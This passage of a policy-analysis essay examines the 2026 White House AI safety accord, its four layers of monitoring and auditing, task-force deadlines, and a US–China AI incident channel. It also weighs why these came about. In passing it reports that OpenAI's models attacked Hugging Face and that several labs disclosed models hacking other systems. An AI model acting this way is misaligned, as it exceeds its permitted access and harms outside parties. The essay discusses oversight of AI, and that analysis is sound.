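On September 29, four days after the summit ended, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and Musk's AI company signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Trump. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the four layers of control that they agreed to set up:

1. The company monitors its models' abilities and alignment during training and use, and tries to make sure that they don't hack other systems.
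2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works.
3. An outside auditor or evaluator checks it too.
4. Independent members of the board receive the reports and make sure that the company fixes any problems.

This resembles the way companies control their finances. The outside auditor assesses whether the company's controls work, not whether a model is safe enough to release or whether the company is moving too fast. The accord sets no limit on pace, so a company could install all four layers and still move as fast as it can, though fixing a serious problem found by an auditor might take time.

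The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set common standards. That could help them coordinate, though White House approval doesn't by itself exempt them from antitrust law.

The accord creates no new legal requirements. Amodei told reporters that it was only "a start", while David Sacks, who was still advising Trump on AI, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, as Basu reported. People who hoped for regulation and people who hoped to avoid it could both support the text, which probably made it easier to sign.

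At first the accord had no deadlines. The White House task force that oversees it adopted a charter in October, according to *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026). On December 3 the task force and the six companies agreed that each company would have an internal safety team and an outside auditor by December 31. A Chinese financial news item, *特朗普AI任务组设年底大限 六巨头须聘外部审计师* (CFi.CN, 2026), adds that the companies will also publish a plan by that date for technical safeguards in areas such as cybersecurity and biosecurity, and will set minimum standards for their internal controls by the end of January. The parties also set a January date for board reviews, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026).

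Deadlines make it easier for outsiders to notice a broken promise, but Faisal (2026), in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*, pointed out that companies face no penalty for missing them. The companies also hire their own auditors, who have some reason to be lenient if they want their contracts renewed. This is a familiar problem in financial auditing.

The accord is a weaker version of Amodei's first step. It takes the idea of common standards from his second step, but not the limits on the rate of progress. By November Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators, and Amodei was asking for legislation that included "speed limits" on AI systems that improve themselves. With a law, unlike a pact, companies wouldn't need to trust one another or worry about an antitrust suit. But a law would apply only to companies within its reach, which is why the rivalry with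 China remains an issue.

### Why the agreements came when they did

The agreements came soon after the warnings. Bessent proposed the incident channel 12 days after Coxon resigned, and the companies signed the White House accord 17 days after Amodei published his essay. But a lot else was happening in September, so the warnings may not have led to the agreements.

The incidents best explain what the agreements cover. The governments set up their channel for incidents, not for a distant superintelligence. Mascellino connects the accord's wording about models that hack other systems to the incidents Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta disclosed before signing it.

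The incidents don't explain the timing as well. OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face in July, and the agreements came two months later. In between, people who had spent years worrying about AI explained why everyone should be alarmed by the attack even though it hurt nobody. Without them, officials might have treated it as an ordinary security failure at one company. But the same people had given similar warnings before July with much less success, so the agreements probably depended as much on the incidents as on the warnings.

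Trade diplomacy can also explain the timing of the US–China channel. Trump and Xi had already met in Beijing in May, and both governments wanted to keep their trade truce going. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) lists the channel among the results of a summit that also produced a two-month extension of the truce, a promise of lower tariffs on about $30 billion of goods, and Chinese purchases of American coal. Officials preparing a summit look for things both leaders can announce, and an incident channel sounds important but requires little from either government.

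That explains why there was a summit and why it produced some agreements, but not why one of them was about AI accidents. The leaders already had agreements to announce on coal and on two pandas for an American zoo, according to ChinaTechNews' *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026). The accidents and warnings probably put AI on the agenda of a summit that would have taken place anyway.

Election politics is more relevant to the White House accord. Trump signed it five weeks before the midterm elections, after former president Barack Obama had urged Democrats to make AI a campaign issue. A poll by the Annenberg Public Policy Center found that 61% of Americans, including 54% of Republicans, opposed a new data center in their community. The accord let Trump show voters that he was doing something about AI without regulating the companies whose investment he wanted.

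The task force set its deadlines a month after the vote, when the White House would probably have lost interest if the election had been its only reason. This is modest evidence that officials had other reasons too, though following up on a voluntary accord does not take much effort.

### Did the message open the talks or keep them shallow?

People who defend the double message can point out how much the US position changed in September. On September 14 Trump was calling the warnings a conspiracy, and eleven days later his government agreed to discuss AI's "risks and benefits" with China, its main rival. That phrase is an example of dual framing. Both governments used it when they announced the dialogue, and neither added that the winner takes everything. ChinaTechNews also reported Xi as saying that AI must develop under human control, so the danger claim gave each side something it could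 say to the other.

Small agreements can lead to larger ones. According to ABC News, Wang Zichen, of the Center for China and Globalization in Beijing, thought the emphasis on regular contact between officials and on handling crises might make stability between the countries last longer. George Chen, a consultant whom Sedensky quoted, thought other countries might copy the notification system. Officials who have spent a year discussing accidents will know more about what they could inspect if they ever negotiate a limit.

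However, American and Chinese officials had already been in contact about AI, so the warnings probably helped to revive and widen those contacts rather than start them. Officials from the two countries met in Geneva in May 2024, and that November Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Curi and Caputo described the September meetings in New York as building on earlier discussions.

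Critics can reasonably attribute the modest results to the rivalry claim, which both sides cited. Trump refused to slow down because he thought China would win, and the Chinese commerce ministry dismissed Amodei's proposal because Amodei wanted to deny China chips. The governments agreed only to steps that didn't reduce their chances of winning, such as exchanging warnings, and the American companies accepted audits on much the same terms.

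But Amodei's wording probably had little effect on the talks. If he had left out the request about chips, the commerce ministry would have lost its best evidence, and his appeal for cooperation would have sounded more sincere. Trump would still have wanted to beat China, as he had said long before the essay. China would still have been behind, and its foreign ministry would still have objected to slowing down. The rivalry claim limited the talks mainly because governments already believed it, and one executive's essay was unlikely to change their minds.

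The bargain itself also has a problem. Amodei asked China for restraint and offered a safer world in return, but China would get some of that safety anyway if American companies slowed down alone. The most obvious addition the United States could make to the offer is advanced chips, but someone who believes the rivalry claim won't give them up. Yet the Trump administration has allowed Nvidia to sell some advanced chips to China for commercial reasons, without getting any limit on AI development in return.
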